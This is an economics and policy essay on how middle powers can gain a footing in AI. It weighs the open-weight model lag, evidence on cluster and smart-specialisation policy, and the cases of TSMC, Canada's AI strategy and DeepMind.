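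The lag is longer on cyber tasks, which matter most for security. In October, the best open model on these tasks matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated a lag of four to seven months, as Semafor reported in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Public tests may also make open models look better than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on those with private data. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model to a test they have seen.

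A lag in months reveals little about what a model can't do, so Mozilla also compared the length of tasks that models can complete, using data from METR. METR rates a task by how long it takes a skilled person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Mozilla's estimated lag of 4.4 months means that the best closed model can manage tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open one can. If the closed model manages twelve-hour tasks, the open one manages tasks of about seven hours.

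For much office work that difference hardly matters. ORF Middle East judges that Chinese open-weight models are now good enough for most business workloads. Woodward and Rogoyski say the same of much defensive security work, such as sorting logs and deciding which patches to install first. Leicht argues that firms with slightly weaker AI may still lose business to foreign rivals, as slower traders do in high-frequency finance, and that a country whose attackers have better models than its defenders has a security problem however good its own models are. He may be right about security, where there is a direct opponent. The finance comparison is less convincing, because in most industries being slightly faster doesn't win a firm all the business.

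Open weights also become a weaker fallback as closed models improve. Leicht writes that nobody can stockpile AI capability, which is true of computing time but not quite true of weights, since a government can store them on its own disks indefinitely. But Mozilla estimates that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. If that continued for a year with no new open model, a stored model would be 16.4 months behind closed models and could handle tasks only about an eighth as long. Open weights therefore work as a hedge only if developers keep releasing new ones, which nobody has promised to do.

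Most of the best open models come from a handful of Chinese companies. These companies may stop releasing them when they need to earn more from their models, or Beijing may make them stop, for example if someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese targets. Leicht also suspects that China could share less once other countries rely on its models. American companies have a reason to hold back too, since it is hard to meet revenue targets while giving the best product away.

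In July 2026, reports that the US government was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models created further doubt. On 22 July the Little Tech Association wrote to officials on behalf of 179 founders and companies, asking for safeguards based on what a model can do and who uses it, rather than on whether its weights are public. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others published a statement arguing that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers. The leading closed-model developers did not sign it. Woodward and Rogoyski, citing an Axios report, write that OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite case in Washington that week.

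By September, Mozilla reported that Washington had debated a ban and decided against it. A future ban could stop American cloud companies from hosting the model, and Washington could press allies to follow, but copies already stored on servers abroad would remain. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies, with enough hardware to run them, instead of relying on a hosting service.

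### When does adoption pay more than a niche?

Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues set out four scenarios for middle powers in October 2026. The scenarios differ in how fast the frontier advances and how large the "frontier premium" is, meaning the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap ones.

In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the gap is large. Leading labs find ways to prevent distillation, the training of a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. It then has the means and the motive to ration the best models, and countries that rely on adopting AI well would be left with second-rate ones. A niche in the supply chain is more valuable here, because it may be the only thing that keeps a country supplied.

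The other three scenarios are called Transform or Die, Tiered Access and Adopt for Advantage. Their names suggest how the remaining combinations fit:

- Transform or Die suits fast progress with a small gap. Every country can get excellent models cheaply, and the ones that reorganise fastest pull ahead. Adoption pays more, though a bottleneck would help to replace lost tax revenue.
- Tiered Access suits slow progress with a large gap. The United States can still favour some buyers over others, so a niche pays more, but a country in a low tier loses ground slowly and has time to negotiate.
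- Adopt for Advantage suits slow progress with a small gap. Adoption clearly pays more, since there is little to withhold and suppliers compete on price.

Whether Washington would restrict access also depends on what AI turns out to be good for. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* distinguishes a world in which AI matters mainly for military power from one in which it matters mainly for economic growth. A government can benefit from a weapon while keeping it to itself, but to get economic value from a lead in AI, it has to let firms use the models, and ideally allies too.

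The present looks closest to Transform or Die for ordinary work and nearer to Chokepoint World for cyber security. That could change even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed ones. With a lag of 4.4 months and task length doubling every 5.5 months, closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models can. If task length doubled every three months, the same lag would make those tasks 2.8 times as long. Faster progress therefore widens the gap and moves the world towards the scenario in which importing AI is least safe.

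Winter-Levy considers chokepoints valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those where AI threatens middle powers most. Adoption still matters, since a country that can't use AI well gains little from guaranteed access to it. But chokepoints take much longer to build. A ministry can start using better models this year, while Taiwan's present position in chips goes back to investments it made in the early 1980s. A government that waits to see which scenario arrives can still speed up adoption, but if it doesn't already have a chokepoint, it will probably be too late to build one.

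## What does cluster policy teach about creating a national speciality?

A country without a chokepoint can try to build one. Governments have tried to build specialities for decades, usually by paying firms and universities in one region and one field to work together, and economists have evaluated the results. Most of the programmes they studied had nothing to do with AI, but Canada has taken a similar approach to AI since 2017, which provides a direct test.

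### Why related firms gather

The economist Alfred Marshall gave the standard explanation of clusters in 1890. Firms in the same trade share a pool of skilled workers. Together they buy enough to keep specialised suppliers in business. They also learn from each other, because people change jobs, talk, and copy what works at nearby firms. Each new firm strengthens these advantages, so a place that gets ahead tends to stay ahead for a while.

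Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, turned the idea into policy advice a century later. He argued that local rivalry, demanding customers, good suppliers and skilled inputs reinforce one another, and that governments should strengthen all four. Ministries around the world took up his advice, but many ignored his warning that officials should back a cluster only if its first firms had already survived in the market.

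Duranton (2011), in *California Dreamin’*, reviewed the evidence on clusters and found more support for shared workers and supplier links than for learning. A 1993 study found that inventors were nearly three times as likely to cite patents from their own metropolitan area. Later work put the local bias at 25 per cent or less and found that it faded quickly. Patent citations may understate how much AI researchers learn from their neighbours, since AI labs keep much of their best knowledge out of patents.

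A thriving cluster is weak evidence that policy works, because good firms and good people seek each other out even without it. Successful companies produce more spin-offs, which tend to settle near their parent companies, and star scientists move to where other star scientists are. A place's own advantages may also explain its cluster. California's wine cluster may be bigger than upstate New York's simply because making wine is more profitable there.

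Frederick Terman, the Stanford dean who oversaw the early growth of Silicon Valley, later tried to repeat it in New Jersey for Bell Labs and failed. Duranton also cites a 2003 survey of more than 700 clusters, in which Hsinchu in Taiwan, the home of TSMC, was the only one that a government had successfully created from nothing. The survey shows how rarely clusters come from policy, but it doesn't show how often cluster policy succeeds.

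### What happened when governments paid

To measure what a programme achieved, an evaluator has to estimate what would have happened without it. The usual method, difference-in-differences, takes the change among firms or regions that got the money and subtracts the change among similar ones that didn't. The estimate depends heavily on how similar the two groups are.

From 1999 the French government subsidised groups of firms in particular sectors and places through its "local productive systems" programme. Martin, Mayer and Mayneris (2010), in *Public support to clusters*, followed firms inside and outside the programme from before it started. They found that the money had gone to sectors and regions in relative decline, did not reverse the decline in productivity, and had no robust effect on jobs or exports. Duranton reports that the productivity of the subsidised firms fell by about 5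 per cent relative to others between 1996 and 2004. He thinks the programme was too small to have caused a fall that large, and that either weak firms had sought the money or officials had steered it to them.

Germany tried to avoid this by making regions compete. Seventeen entered the BioRegio contest for biotechnology, and a jury picked four winners, partly based on how many biotech firms and research facilities they already had. Three of them got about €25 million each and Jena got €15 million. The winners also got favoured access to ordinary federal research grants. A second contest, BioProfile, shared €50 million among three more winners from 2001.

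Engel, Mitze and colleagues (2011), in *Does the Support of Innovative Clusters Sustainably Foster R&D Activity?*, compared winners, losers and non-entrants in the BioRegio contest across Germany's 426 districts from 1991 to 2007. During the funding period, the winners had 72 per cent more patent applications and 37 per cent more federally funded research projects than the losers' trend implied.

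The patent result is weaker than it looks, because the comparison leaves out the losing regions that later won BioProfile, which were probably the strongest losers. When Engel and colleagues included them and looked at patents from 1998 to 2002, the winners' lead over all losers shrank to 15 per cent. The BioRegio winners were 28 per cent behind the future BioProfile winners, although BioProfile funding didn't start until 2001. So a good part of the apparent effect may be growth that strong biotech regions would have had without the prize.

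The effect also faded. The winners' share of federal biotech funding rose from 32.1 to 33.8 per cent during the contest, then fell to 27.3 per cent. Losing regions gained nothing measurable from organising themselves to compete, though the government had hoped they would. The published version of the study, *Does Cluster Policy Trigger R&D Activity?* (Engel, Mitze and colleagues, 2013), describes the long-term results as mixed. *BioRegio, BioProfile and the Rise of the German Biotech Industry* (Dohse and Staehler) credits the contests with helping to start commercial biotech in Germany, but concludes that isolated government action can't make such an industry self-sustaining.

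Bavaria's programme, also from 1999, has the best result for innovation itself. *Industrial innovation* (Falck, Heblich and Kipar, 2010) compared the target industries in Bavaria with the same industries elsewhere in Germany and with other Bavarian industries. The policy made firms in the target industries 4.6 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to innovate, while their research spending fell by 19.4 per cent on average. Firms found it easier to share knowledge and work with public institutes under the policy, which may have saved them money. Public money may also have replaced some of their own spending. An earlier version of the paper found that large firms accounted for most of the extra innovation.

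France tried again on a larger scale in 2004, with 71 "competitiveness clusters" that brought companies together with public laboratories and universities. *France's Business Clusters Found to Pay Off* (2017), published by the French government's policy-analysis body, France Stratégie, reports that member firms hired 27.5 per cent more research staff between 2005 and 2012 than comparable firms. Each euro of public money led to about three euros of research spending, almost two of them from the firms. But in 2012 the members did no better than other firms in sales, patents, exports, total staff or value added.

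France Stratégie's *Competitiveness clusters* (2020), a follow-up with data to 2015, found a similar boost to research spending among small and medium-sized firms, but no measurable effect among larger ones. Firms in the clusters were working with a wider range of partners, but the number of collaborations was falling.

Cluster funding can increase research, especially in small firms. It is much harder to find cases where that research led to sales the region would not otherwise have had, though seven or eight years may be too short to see them. For a middle power that wants other countries to depend on it, sales and exports matter most, and neither changed in France.

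### Are the gains too small to bother with?

Duranton's main objection to cluster policy is that the benefit would be small even if governments knew how to create clusters. Economists measure this benefit as an elasticity, the percentage rise in productivity that goes with a 1 per cent rise in a place's specialisation in an industry. Most estimates lie between 0.02 and 0.10, with a midpoint of 0.04 or 0.05. At 0.04, doubling a region's specialisation raises productivity by about 3 per cent, and a 10 per cent gain requires nearly eleven times the specialisation.

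Even this is probably an overestimate, because better workers tend to choose bigger clusters. When economists controlled for skills in French data, the elasticity for wages fell from 0.043 to 0.021. The C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian think tank, similarly estimates that doubling an industry's concentration raises blue-collar wages by about 1 per cent in an average manufacturing industry and white-collar wages by about 5 per cent in high-tech industries.

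Duranton adds that specialising is risky. Rochester, in New York State, dominated photography until digital cameras made Kodak's film obsolete, and high-tech clusters relocate more often than others. Governments are also badly placed to choose a speciality, because officials know less than firms about the firms' prospects, voters know less than officials, and a biotech park attracts more publicity than a bus lane. Duranton would rather have local governments improve transport and land use, where they understand the problem and voters can see the result.

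One reply is that clusters may increase invention more than wages. The economist Enrico Moretti concluded in 2021, from American patents filed between 1971 and 2007, that larger technology clusters cause more patenting. Wiebe (2026) has re-examined that evidence, and the question remains open. Duranton, however, cites work finding that local specialisation reduces innovation and that a varied local economy increases it.

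A better reply for a middle power is that Duranton measures the wrong benefit. The elasticities describe average productivity in average industries, but a government that wants a chokepoint cares about the rare case in which the rest of the world comes to depend on one place. It might also accept no productivity gain in exchange for security of supply. Outcomes vary widely around the average, and one success like TSMC could pay for many failed science parks.

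I think that answers Duranton's argument about how large the gains from success can be, but not his argument about how likely success is. A government that accepts a low chance of success needs to know what made the successful case different.

### How Taiwan got TSMC

Taiwan's government founded the Industrial Technology Research Institute (ITRI) in 1973 to bring new technology into local industry. In 1976 ITRI licensed an already old chip-making process from the American company RCA and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. The engineers then came home and ran it in a pilot factory. ITRI spun off its first chip company, UMC, in 1980, the year the Hsinchu science park opened.

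In 1985 the government recruited Morris Chang, who had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments, to run ITRI. TSMC followed in 1987, with the state putting up about 48 per cent of the capital. The Dutch company Philips, which had co-founded the lithography firm ASML three years earlier, took 27.5 per cent and supplied technology and patent licences. Officials pressed wealthy Taiwanese families and firms to provide most of the rest.

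Chang planned for TSMC to make chips only for other companies and never to sell its own designs. Most chip companies then had their own factories, so TSMC had few obvious customers. But designers could give TSMC their plans without helping a competitor, and as factories became more expensive, more designers chose not to build any.

Taiwan's approach had little in common with an ordinary cluster programme, which spreads grants over many firms, leaves the technical work to them, and ends after about five years. Taiwan funded one public institute, whose own engineers could run a chip line, for fourteen years before TSMC existed. It then took a large stake in TSMC, a single company with an experienced chief executive, a foreign partner and a product that foreign customers would need. Taiwan's workers already assembled electronics for export, so making chips was fairly close to what they knew.

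TSMC's success was still partly luck. In 1994 ITRI's next big chip project produced Vanguard, which was meant to give Taiwan a strong position in memory chips. The same institute used much the same method, but Vanguard lost money on memory and eventually became a foundry too. TSMC shows that a state can create a leading position, but Vanguard is a reason not to expect the same method to work every time.

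### Canada's attempt in AI

In 2004 CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, began funding a programme on neural networks led by Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, when most computer scientists had lost interest in them. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest by such a wide margin that the field changed direction. They formed a company, which Google bought the next year for $44 million. One of the students, Ilya Sutskever, later co-founded OpenAI in California.

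Canada's federal government launched a national AI strategy in 2017, with C$125 million over five years for research posts and for institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. A second phase added C$443.8 million for 2021 to 2031. CIFAR's *Statement on Canada’s National AI Strategy* (2026) counts more than 140 research chairs appointed so far, with a plan for nearly 200.

The chairs probably helped to keep researchers in Canada. In a survey for the innovation ministry (ISED)'s *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025), 61 per cent of chair-holders had considered a post abroad, and 42 per cent said their research would not have happened without the money. But recipients have reason to praise a grant, and the evaluation had no comparison group.

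Even so, Canada's relative position got worse. ISED cites a ranking by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, of where the top 0.5 per cent of AI researchers work. In 2019, Canada had 10 per cent of them, second to the United States. By 2022, it had 3 per cent and ranked sixth. The number of AI researchers in Canada was still growing, but other countries were adding them faster.

Limited funding explains some of this. The first phase came to C$25 million a year, or about US$18 million. That is enough to hire about three senior researchers at the $5–8 million each that Leicht expects a new frontier company to pay. The government was also slow to provide computing power, with a C$40 million project to give researchers more running one to two years late.

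Scale AI, based in Montreal, is the part of Canada's effort that most resembles a European cluster programme. It is one of five "superclusters" that the government chose in 2018, and it shares the cost of projects that bring AI into supply chains. One project schedules cranes, and another predicts ship arrivals at the Port of Montreal. The government had originally meant to make a few big bets. But regional politics spread the money more evenly across the country, according to a study by the political scientists David Wolfe and Travis Southin, described in Research Money's *Government failed to learn previous policy lessons in creating the innovation “superclusters” program*.

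ISED (2022) put the initial federal funding for Scale AI at about C$230 million and found that partners had added C$2.80 for every federal dollar in its technology projects. The OECD's *Scale AI (Canada)* reports that the ratio had fallen to 1.6 by 2025, with 162 projects worth C$673 million. A matching ratio shows that companies are willing to take part, but they might have spent the money anyway. People interviewed for the 2022 evaluation thought Air Canada and Boeing might well have spent it without federal funding, while smaller firms would have done less, much as in France.

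In ISED's later survey, 38 per cent of recipients with AI projects across the five clusters said they would have dropped their project without the funding. The rest said they would have gone ahead in some form, often later or on a smaller scale.

Estimates of the wider benefit are weak. Scale AI's projects are supposed to create C$7 billion of value by 2030, but that is a forecast, and the OECD's case study rests on five interviews and published documents. The government hoped the five superclusters together would add C$50 billion to GDP. University Affairs' *What's happening with Canada's superclusters?* reports that Canada's Parliamentary Budget Office thought even the most optimistic figure was closer to C$18 billion.

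Much of the profit from Canadian AI has gone abroad. ISED found that many firms sell their intellectual property or move, that American companies dominate the acquisitions, and that 62 per cent of venture capital in 2022–23 was foreign. In 2020, California's ServiceNow bought Montreal's Element AI, which had raised more than $250 million and was supposed to become a national champion, for a reported $230 million. According to the news site paNOW, the AI institutes told the government in a request for more money that Canadian inventions and inventors "frequently leave the country". The government concedes in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) that too much Canadian innovation is "captured and scaled elsewhere".

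Scale AI reports a better result, with Canadians owning all the intellectual property from its first 100 projects. But a rule about who owns an invention when a project ends doesn't stop a foreign company from buying the owner later. And although crane-scheduling software is useful, the United States could replace it without much difficulty.

### Who keeps what a cluster creates?

Britain had the same problem with a much more valuable company. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the company was about three years old and had almost no revenue. British ministers had few legal grounds to stop the sale. Since January 2022, the National Security and Investment Act has let them block takeovers in sensitive fields, including AI.

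DeepMind might not have become what it is without Google, although Chatham House, with hindsight, calls the sale a mistake. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, and its parent covered the losses and supplied the computing power. To keep it independent, Britain would have had to find a domestic buyer or fund the company itself for years, before anyone knew whether general-purpose AI would make money. Blocking the sale without funding DeepMind might have left Britain with a weaker company, or led the next founders to register their companies in California.

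Britain kept DeepMind's headquarters and many of its researchers in London, and Demis Hassabis, its co-founder, has run Google's main AI research from there since 2023. Some of the know-how spread to other companies, though not always British ones. Arthur Mensch, for example, left DeepMind's Paris office to co-found the French company Mistral. But Britain lost the final say over DeepMind. Its leaders spent years asking Google for more legal independence, and the talks ended in 2021 without an agreement.

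A country can keep the final say over a company even when foreigners own most of its shares. Foreign shareholders own most of TSMC, and the Taiwanese state's stake has shrunk to about 6 per cent, but no single foreign company controls it. Its head office, its most advanced factories and most of its engineers are in Taiwan, and moving them would take many years. An AI laboratory's main assets are its researchers and its model weights, which can move abroad much faster.

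## What does smart specialisation add, and has it worked?

Taiwan's workers were already assembling electronics for export when their government set out to make chips. Smart specialisation is an attempt to build on such head starts by spending public research and innovation money on a few fields close to what a place's firms and laboratories already do well. Since 2014, the European Union has required regions that want certain funds to have a smart specialisation plan, so there is now a decade of experience with the policy.

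### From expert advice to a funding condition

The economists Dominique Foray, Paul David and Bronwyn Hall proposed smart specialisation in 2009, as part of an expert group that advised the EU on why its productivity trailed the United States'. Governments had often backed whichever industry was fashionable, whether or not local firms had the skills for it. The three economists wanted each place to start from its existing strengths and move into neighbouring fields.

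Smart specialisation uses "entrepreneurial discovery" so that ministries don't choose the fields alone. Firms, universities and inventors look for openings, and the government decides with them which ones to fund. This partly answers Duranton's complaint about cluster policy, that officials know less than firms about the firms' prospects. But firms that take part also have an interest in the result, and established ones may ask for money for what they already make.

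Balland, Boschma and colleagues (2019) explain in *Smart specialization policy in the European Union* that smart specialisation aims to add new activities that draw on a region's old ones, although the name suggests that the region should do fewer things. A region that makes camera lenses might move into medical imaging, for example, and keep making lenses.

From 2014, a region or country needed a smart specialisation strategy to get research and innovation money from the European Regional Development Fund. The European Court of Auditors, which checks EU spending, reports in *Smart specialisation strategies in the EU* (2025) that this condition covers €73.8 billion for 2014 to 2027. The European Commission checks that each strategy meets formal criteria, such as having a monitoring system, but not whether the chosen fields are sensible. Nobody had tested the concept before the EU adopted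 it. Foray, David and Hall themselves wrote in 2011 that its rapid success was an example of "policy running ahead of theory".

### How to measure whether a new activity is close

Most people would agree that a country should build on its strengths, but a determined minister can argue that almost any field is close to one of them. Balland and colleagues therefore use patents to calculate closeness, much as economists had earlier used exports to calculate it for countries.

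The calculation starts with what a place is already good at, its revealed comparative advantage (RCA):

RCA = (the activity's share of the place's patents) ÷ (the activity's share of all patents)

If 2 per cent of a country's patents are in cryptography, against 1 per cent worldwide, its RCA in cryptography is 2. Only a value above 1 counts as an advantage, and a narrow lead counts the same as a near-monopoly.

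Proximity is how much two activities have in common. Balland and colleagues count how often two technologies appear on the same patent, then adjust for how common each one is. In 2007, César Hidalgo and colleagues measured proximity between exports. They calculated what share of the countries with an advantage in one product also had an advantage in the other, did the same in reverse, and kept the lower figure. If 20 countries have an advantage in lenses, 10 in microscopes and 8 in both, the shares are 40 and 80 per cent, and the proximity is 0.4.

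Relatedness density then measures how much of an activity's neighbourhood a place already occupies:

Relatedness density = (sum of the activity's proximities to the place's existing strengths) ÷ (sum of its proximities to all other activities)

Suppose a country is strong in cryptography and measurement science, and is choosing between AI model evaluation and memory-chip making. The country and the proximities below are invented.

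| Existing activity | Is the country strong in it? | Proximity to model evaluation | Proximity to memory-chip making |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | Yes | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Measurement science | Yes | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Cloud services | No | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Speciality chemicals | No | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Processor manufacturing | No | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Total | | 1.50 | 2.00 |

For model evaluation, the country's two strengths contribute 1.2 out of 1.5, a density of 0.8. For memory chips, they contribute 0.4 out of 2.0, a density of 0.2. This means the country already has most of the related activities that evaluation draws on and few of those that memory chips draw on, but the densities aren't probabilities of success. If the country first became strong in speciality chemicals, its density for memory chips would rise to 0.55 (1.1 out of 2.0), so a country can move towards a distant activity through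 intermediate steps.

The score depends heavily on which activities are in the table. Suppose an analyst adds the development of frontier models, with a proximity to evaluation of 0.9. An AI middle power lacks that activity by definition, so its density for evaluation falls from 0.8 to 0.5 (1.2 out of 2.4). Both figures follow from the formula, but a government that wanted an evaluation institute would have reason to prefer the first table because it gives the higher score.

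### Is the activity worth entering?

Relatedness density indicates how easy an activity would be to enter, but easy activities may bring in little money. Balland and colleagues therefore add a measure of complexity. A technology scores highly if few places are strong in it and those places are also strong in other rare technologies. The assumption is that rivals find such technologies hard to copy, so places that have them can earn more.

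The calculation starts with a table of 282 European regions and 33 broad technologies, with a 1 where a region has an advantage in a technology and a 0 elsewhere. This is then converted into a table of links between technologies. The link from one technology to another is the chance of landing on the second if you pick a random region that is strong in the first, then pick one of that region's strengths at random.

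The complexity scores are the second eigenvector of this second table. An eigenvector is a set of scores, one per technology, that stay in the same proportions when each technology's score is replaced by the average score of the technologies it links to. The first eigenvector gives every technology the same score and so can't rank them, which is why Balland and colleagues use the second. In their data for 2005–09, digital communication, computer technology, biotechnology and semiconductors were among the most complex fields, and textiles and metallurgy were among the least.

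The two measures together sort a region's options into four groups:

- The "high road" leads to complex activities close to existing strengths.
- The "slow road" leads to simple activities close to existing strengths, which are safe but add little.
- A "casino" policy bets on complex activities far from anything the region does.
- A "dead end" is both distant and simple.

Model evaluation would probably be a high-road choice for the invented country and memory chips a casino bet.

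Balland and colleagues applied the method to two regions. In Noord-Brabant, the Dutch region around Eindhoven and the home of ASML, the new technologies closest to existing strengths were mostly complex ones in electrical engineering, while chemistry would have been risky. Extremadura, in western Spain, had no low-risk options. They suggest that Extremadura start with a few chemical technologies and then move on to more complex ones. The method is much more useful to a place that already has many strengths, and a middle power such as Kenya could be in Extremadura's position.

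### Do places do better when they build on what they know?

Balland and colleagues tested the principle on patents in 617 technologies across the same 282 regions between 1985 and 2009. A 10 per cent increase in relatedness density went with a 23 to 26 per cent relative increase in the chance that a region would gain an advantage in a new technology. A 4 per cent chance, for example, would rise to about 5 per cent.

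On average, a technology's complexity made little difference to whether regions entered it. But among the tenth of options most closely related to their existing technologies, regions were slightly more likely to enter the complex ones. Among the least related tenth, complexity had no significant effect. Regions rarely entered complex technologies that were only distantly related to their existing ones, which fits the warning about casinos.

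One weakness of the test is that it measures relative advantage, so a region can "enter" a technology when its own patents stay flat and those of other regions fall. Even real entry doesn't mean that anybody made money. Taiwan's Vanguard was about as close to memory chips as a newcomer can be, and still lost money on them.

In *Do EU regions benefit from Smart Specialisation principles?*, Rigby and colleagues (2022) tested whether following the principle makes a place richer, using data on 145 larger European cities from 1981 to 2015. For each five-year period, they compared the technologies a city took up with those it could have taken up, and the ones it dropped with those it could have dropped. A city scored highly if it moved into complex, related technologies and abandoned simple, unrelated ones. Almost all of this happened before the EU had a smart specialisation policy, so the study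 does not evaluate the policy itself.

A one-unit rise in the normalised index was associated with 4.1 per cent higher GDP growth over five years. When Rigby and colleagues separated the two ingredients, a one-unit rise in complexity was associated with a gain of 5.3 per cent, and complexity was the main reason for the overall result. The index's effect on jobs was positive but of borderline significance, and it disappeared when they tried to rule out reverse causation.

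Reverse causation is a serious concern, because advanced industries may help a city grow, but a booming city also attracts them. Rigby and colleagues addressed this by replacing the actual scores with scores predicted from which cities are near each other. The GDP result held, and relatedness became significant too. But this method works only if a city's location affects its growth solely through the variables in their model, which is a strong assumption because location also affects trade and transport costs.

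The two studies suggest that relatedness helps a place enter a field, while complexity has more to do with whether entering was worthwhile. A government that chose its niche by relatedness alone could end up on the slow road, in a field that is easy to enter but brings little benefit.

Lo Conte, Mina and Rocchetta come closer to testing the policy itself in *Turning technological relatedness into industrial strategy*. They examined output per worker in the manufacturing sectors that 102 regions had named in their official strategies. It rose, provided the sectors were related to technologies the region already had.

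Lo Conte and colleagues tried to separate the effect of choosing a sector from other influences on productivity. They used relatedness to predict which sectors a region would choose, then measured how those predicted choices affected productivity. The estimate therefore covers only choices that regions made because of relatedness. It is also valid only if related sectors would not have done better anyway, and a sector that fits local skills might well grow more productive even if no government document named it.

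### Did regions actually specialise?

Most regions chose fairly similar priorities. For *How 'Smart' Are Smart Specialization Strategies?*, Di Cataldo, Monastiriotis and Rodríguez-Pose (2022) collected 244 national and regional strategies for 2014–20, including some from outside the EU. Information services appeared in 69 per cent of them, computer programming in 68 per cent and medical sciences in 64 per cent. Calabria, in southern Italy, listed 48 economic sectors, and Navarra, in northern Spain, 88 scientific fields.

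They then tested what explained the number of priorities in 168 regions' strategies. Population density and education had no significant effect, and patents per person mattered in only some versions of the test. Better-governed regions listed fewer sectors. When the surrounding regions listed ten more sectors on average, a region listed about two more itself. This tendency was clear where government was weak and absent where it was strong.

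Di Cataldo and colleagues conclude that regions mostly copied each other and paid little attention to their own strengths. Their regressions are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because they explain how many priorities a region had, not which ones. Neighbouring regions may also list similar numbers of sectors because they have similar economies. When the researchers looked at the content of the strategies, they found five broad groups that fitted local economies reasonably well. Tourist areas, for instance, chose culture and leisure.

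Other researchers have compared regions' choices with local strengths more directly, with mixed results. *Evaluating the implementation of Smart Specialisation policy* (Marrocu, Paci and colleagues, 2022) found a good match in only a few regions. But Lo Conte and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Deegan, Broekel and Fitjar, which found that regions were more likely to choose a sector if it was complex and drew on skills that local workers already had. Regions seem to have given some weight to their strengths but also chosen many other sectors.

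The strategies for 2021–27 are not much narrower. In the European Commission's *Smart specialisation 2021-2027* (2025), the consultancies Prognos and CSIL counted 1,064 priorities in 171 strategies, about six per strategy. Only 45 per cent of the priorities named a particular sector or technology, such as aerospace or hydrogen. Most of the others were broad aims that nearly every government shares, like digitalisation, carbon neutrality or health. About a quarter of the strategies named no particular sector or technology.

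Prognos and CSIL also found that 84 per cent of the priorities matched technologies that the EU considers strategic, which they count as a success. It could equally mean that regions have learned to describe their priorities in terms the EU favours. According to the same study, Austria followed the EU in prioritising life sciences, but the priority underperformed because the country had too little capacity in the field.

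A short list of priorities can still cover many fields. The ECA found that Bavaria's five priorities contained 25 sub-fields, and that "mobility" covered both aerospace technology and infrastructure for future transport. Denmark moved the task of choosing priorities from its regions to a national body because the regions had largely chosen the same fields.

Entrepreneurial discovery was hard to keep going. In Extremadura, 600 people helped design the first strategy, partly because they expected a large increase in research money, but participation fell once the strategy was in place. In the ECA's survey of the responsible authorities, 46 per cent found the process very or extremely demanding, and more than two-thirds of those were in less innovative regions, which Foray most wanted the policy to transform.

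The strategies' priorities also received only part of the money. A study for the Commission searched the descriptions of more than 86,000 projects from 2014–20 for keywords and could link 57 per cent of them to their region's priorities.

Nobody knows what the programme as a whole achieved. By July 2025, more than ten years after the programme began, the Commission had not evaluated its effect across the EU. Two World Bank pilot studies, of Pomorskie in Poland and the Basque Country in Spain, found that it could help chosen sectors grow, but couldn't separate the effect of the strategy from that of the grants that came with it. Every region that wanted the money had to write a strategy, so there are no similar regions without one to compare them with, as there were in Germany's BioRegio contest, where some regions applied and lost.

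In the ECA's survey, 80 per cent of the authorities that replied said they would write a strategy or something similar even if the EU didn't require it. This suggests that officials find planning useful, but only 58 per cent of the authorities replied, and those that value the exercise may have been more willing to do so.

The evidence for the principle of smart specialisation is stronger than the evidence for the programme. Places find it easier to enter fields close to what they already know, and there are signs that they gain when those fields are advanced. But a government can announce a policy based on this principle without choosing which fields to prioritise.

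### Does relatedness predict where AI grows?

AI also seems to build on related skills. Xiao and Boschma (2022), in *The emergence of artificial intelligence in European regions*, studied patents from 233 European regions and found that AI inventions draw heavily, and increasingly, on knowledge from information and communication technology (ICT). A local ICT base was highly relevant to whether a region invented in AI, especially in regions that had only recently caught up.

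That is encouraging for a country with good software and telecoms firms but no famous AI laboratory. But it doesn't help much in choosing a niche, because nearly every advanced economy has an ICT industry. The patents Xiao and Boschma studied also predate ChatGPT and measure AI invention in general, so they provide little evidence about who can test a frontier model or build a data centre.

Companies may follow a different pattern from patents. Vásquez, Sandulli and Gallego studied the growth of the AI industry in seven major European regions, and consider it unsettled whether the usual advantages of clusters explain where AI start-ups locate. In *The geography of artificial intelligence in European regions*, Buarque, Casas and colleagues (2026) look at the use of AI as well as invention, and still describe the geography of AI as deeply uneven.

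AI may also weaken the rule that places should stay close to what they know. Some recent work on European patents finds that in regions with more AI expertise, invention in other fields depends less on how close those fields are to the region's existing strengths. If an AI system can supply some of the knowledge a region lacks, the region can enter distant fields more easily. So can everyone else, which may make a niche that rests on scarce expertise harder to keep.

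### What carries over from regions to states?

The basic finding about relatedness should apply to countries, since economists first developed these measures using data on national exports. Several EU members, including Czechia and Denmark, also have a single national strategy. Foray, David and Hall's original proposal was about sectors, and its advocates turned it into a regional policy only later.

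A state can also do more than a region to develop the capabilities needed for a field far from its existing industries, because it controls visas, defence contracts and the rules on foreign takeovers. Taiwan's long preparation for TSMC in effect raised its relatedness density before it made the large investment.

Countries planning AI strategies face the same temptation to copy one another. Most of the government AI projects that CNAS counted build infrastructure such as data centres. Some of these countries need the capacity for their own use, but they can't all specialise in providing it.

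The comparison starts to fail on security. Rigby and colleagues' index rewards a city for abandoning simple technologies that have little to do with its other work. A city can do this safely because it can still buy them from the rest of the EU. A state that gives up its own data centres to concentrate on AI evaluation may find that a foreign government has cut off what it planned to import, as happened in June 2026. The state may therefore need to keep some activities that score badly on both relatedness and complexity.

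Regions of the EU also share a single market, so Bavaria can't put a tariff on Catalonia or refuse it an export licence. States can do both to each other, and can subsidise a firm until its new foreign competitor gives up. A relatedness score doesn't account for any of this, so it would be the same the day before an American chip ban and the day after. The score also doesn't measure bargaining power, since a country can be very good at something its customers could easily buy elsewhere.

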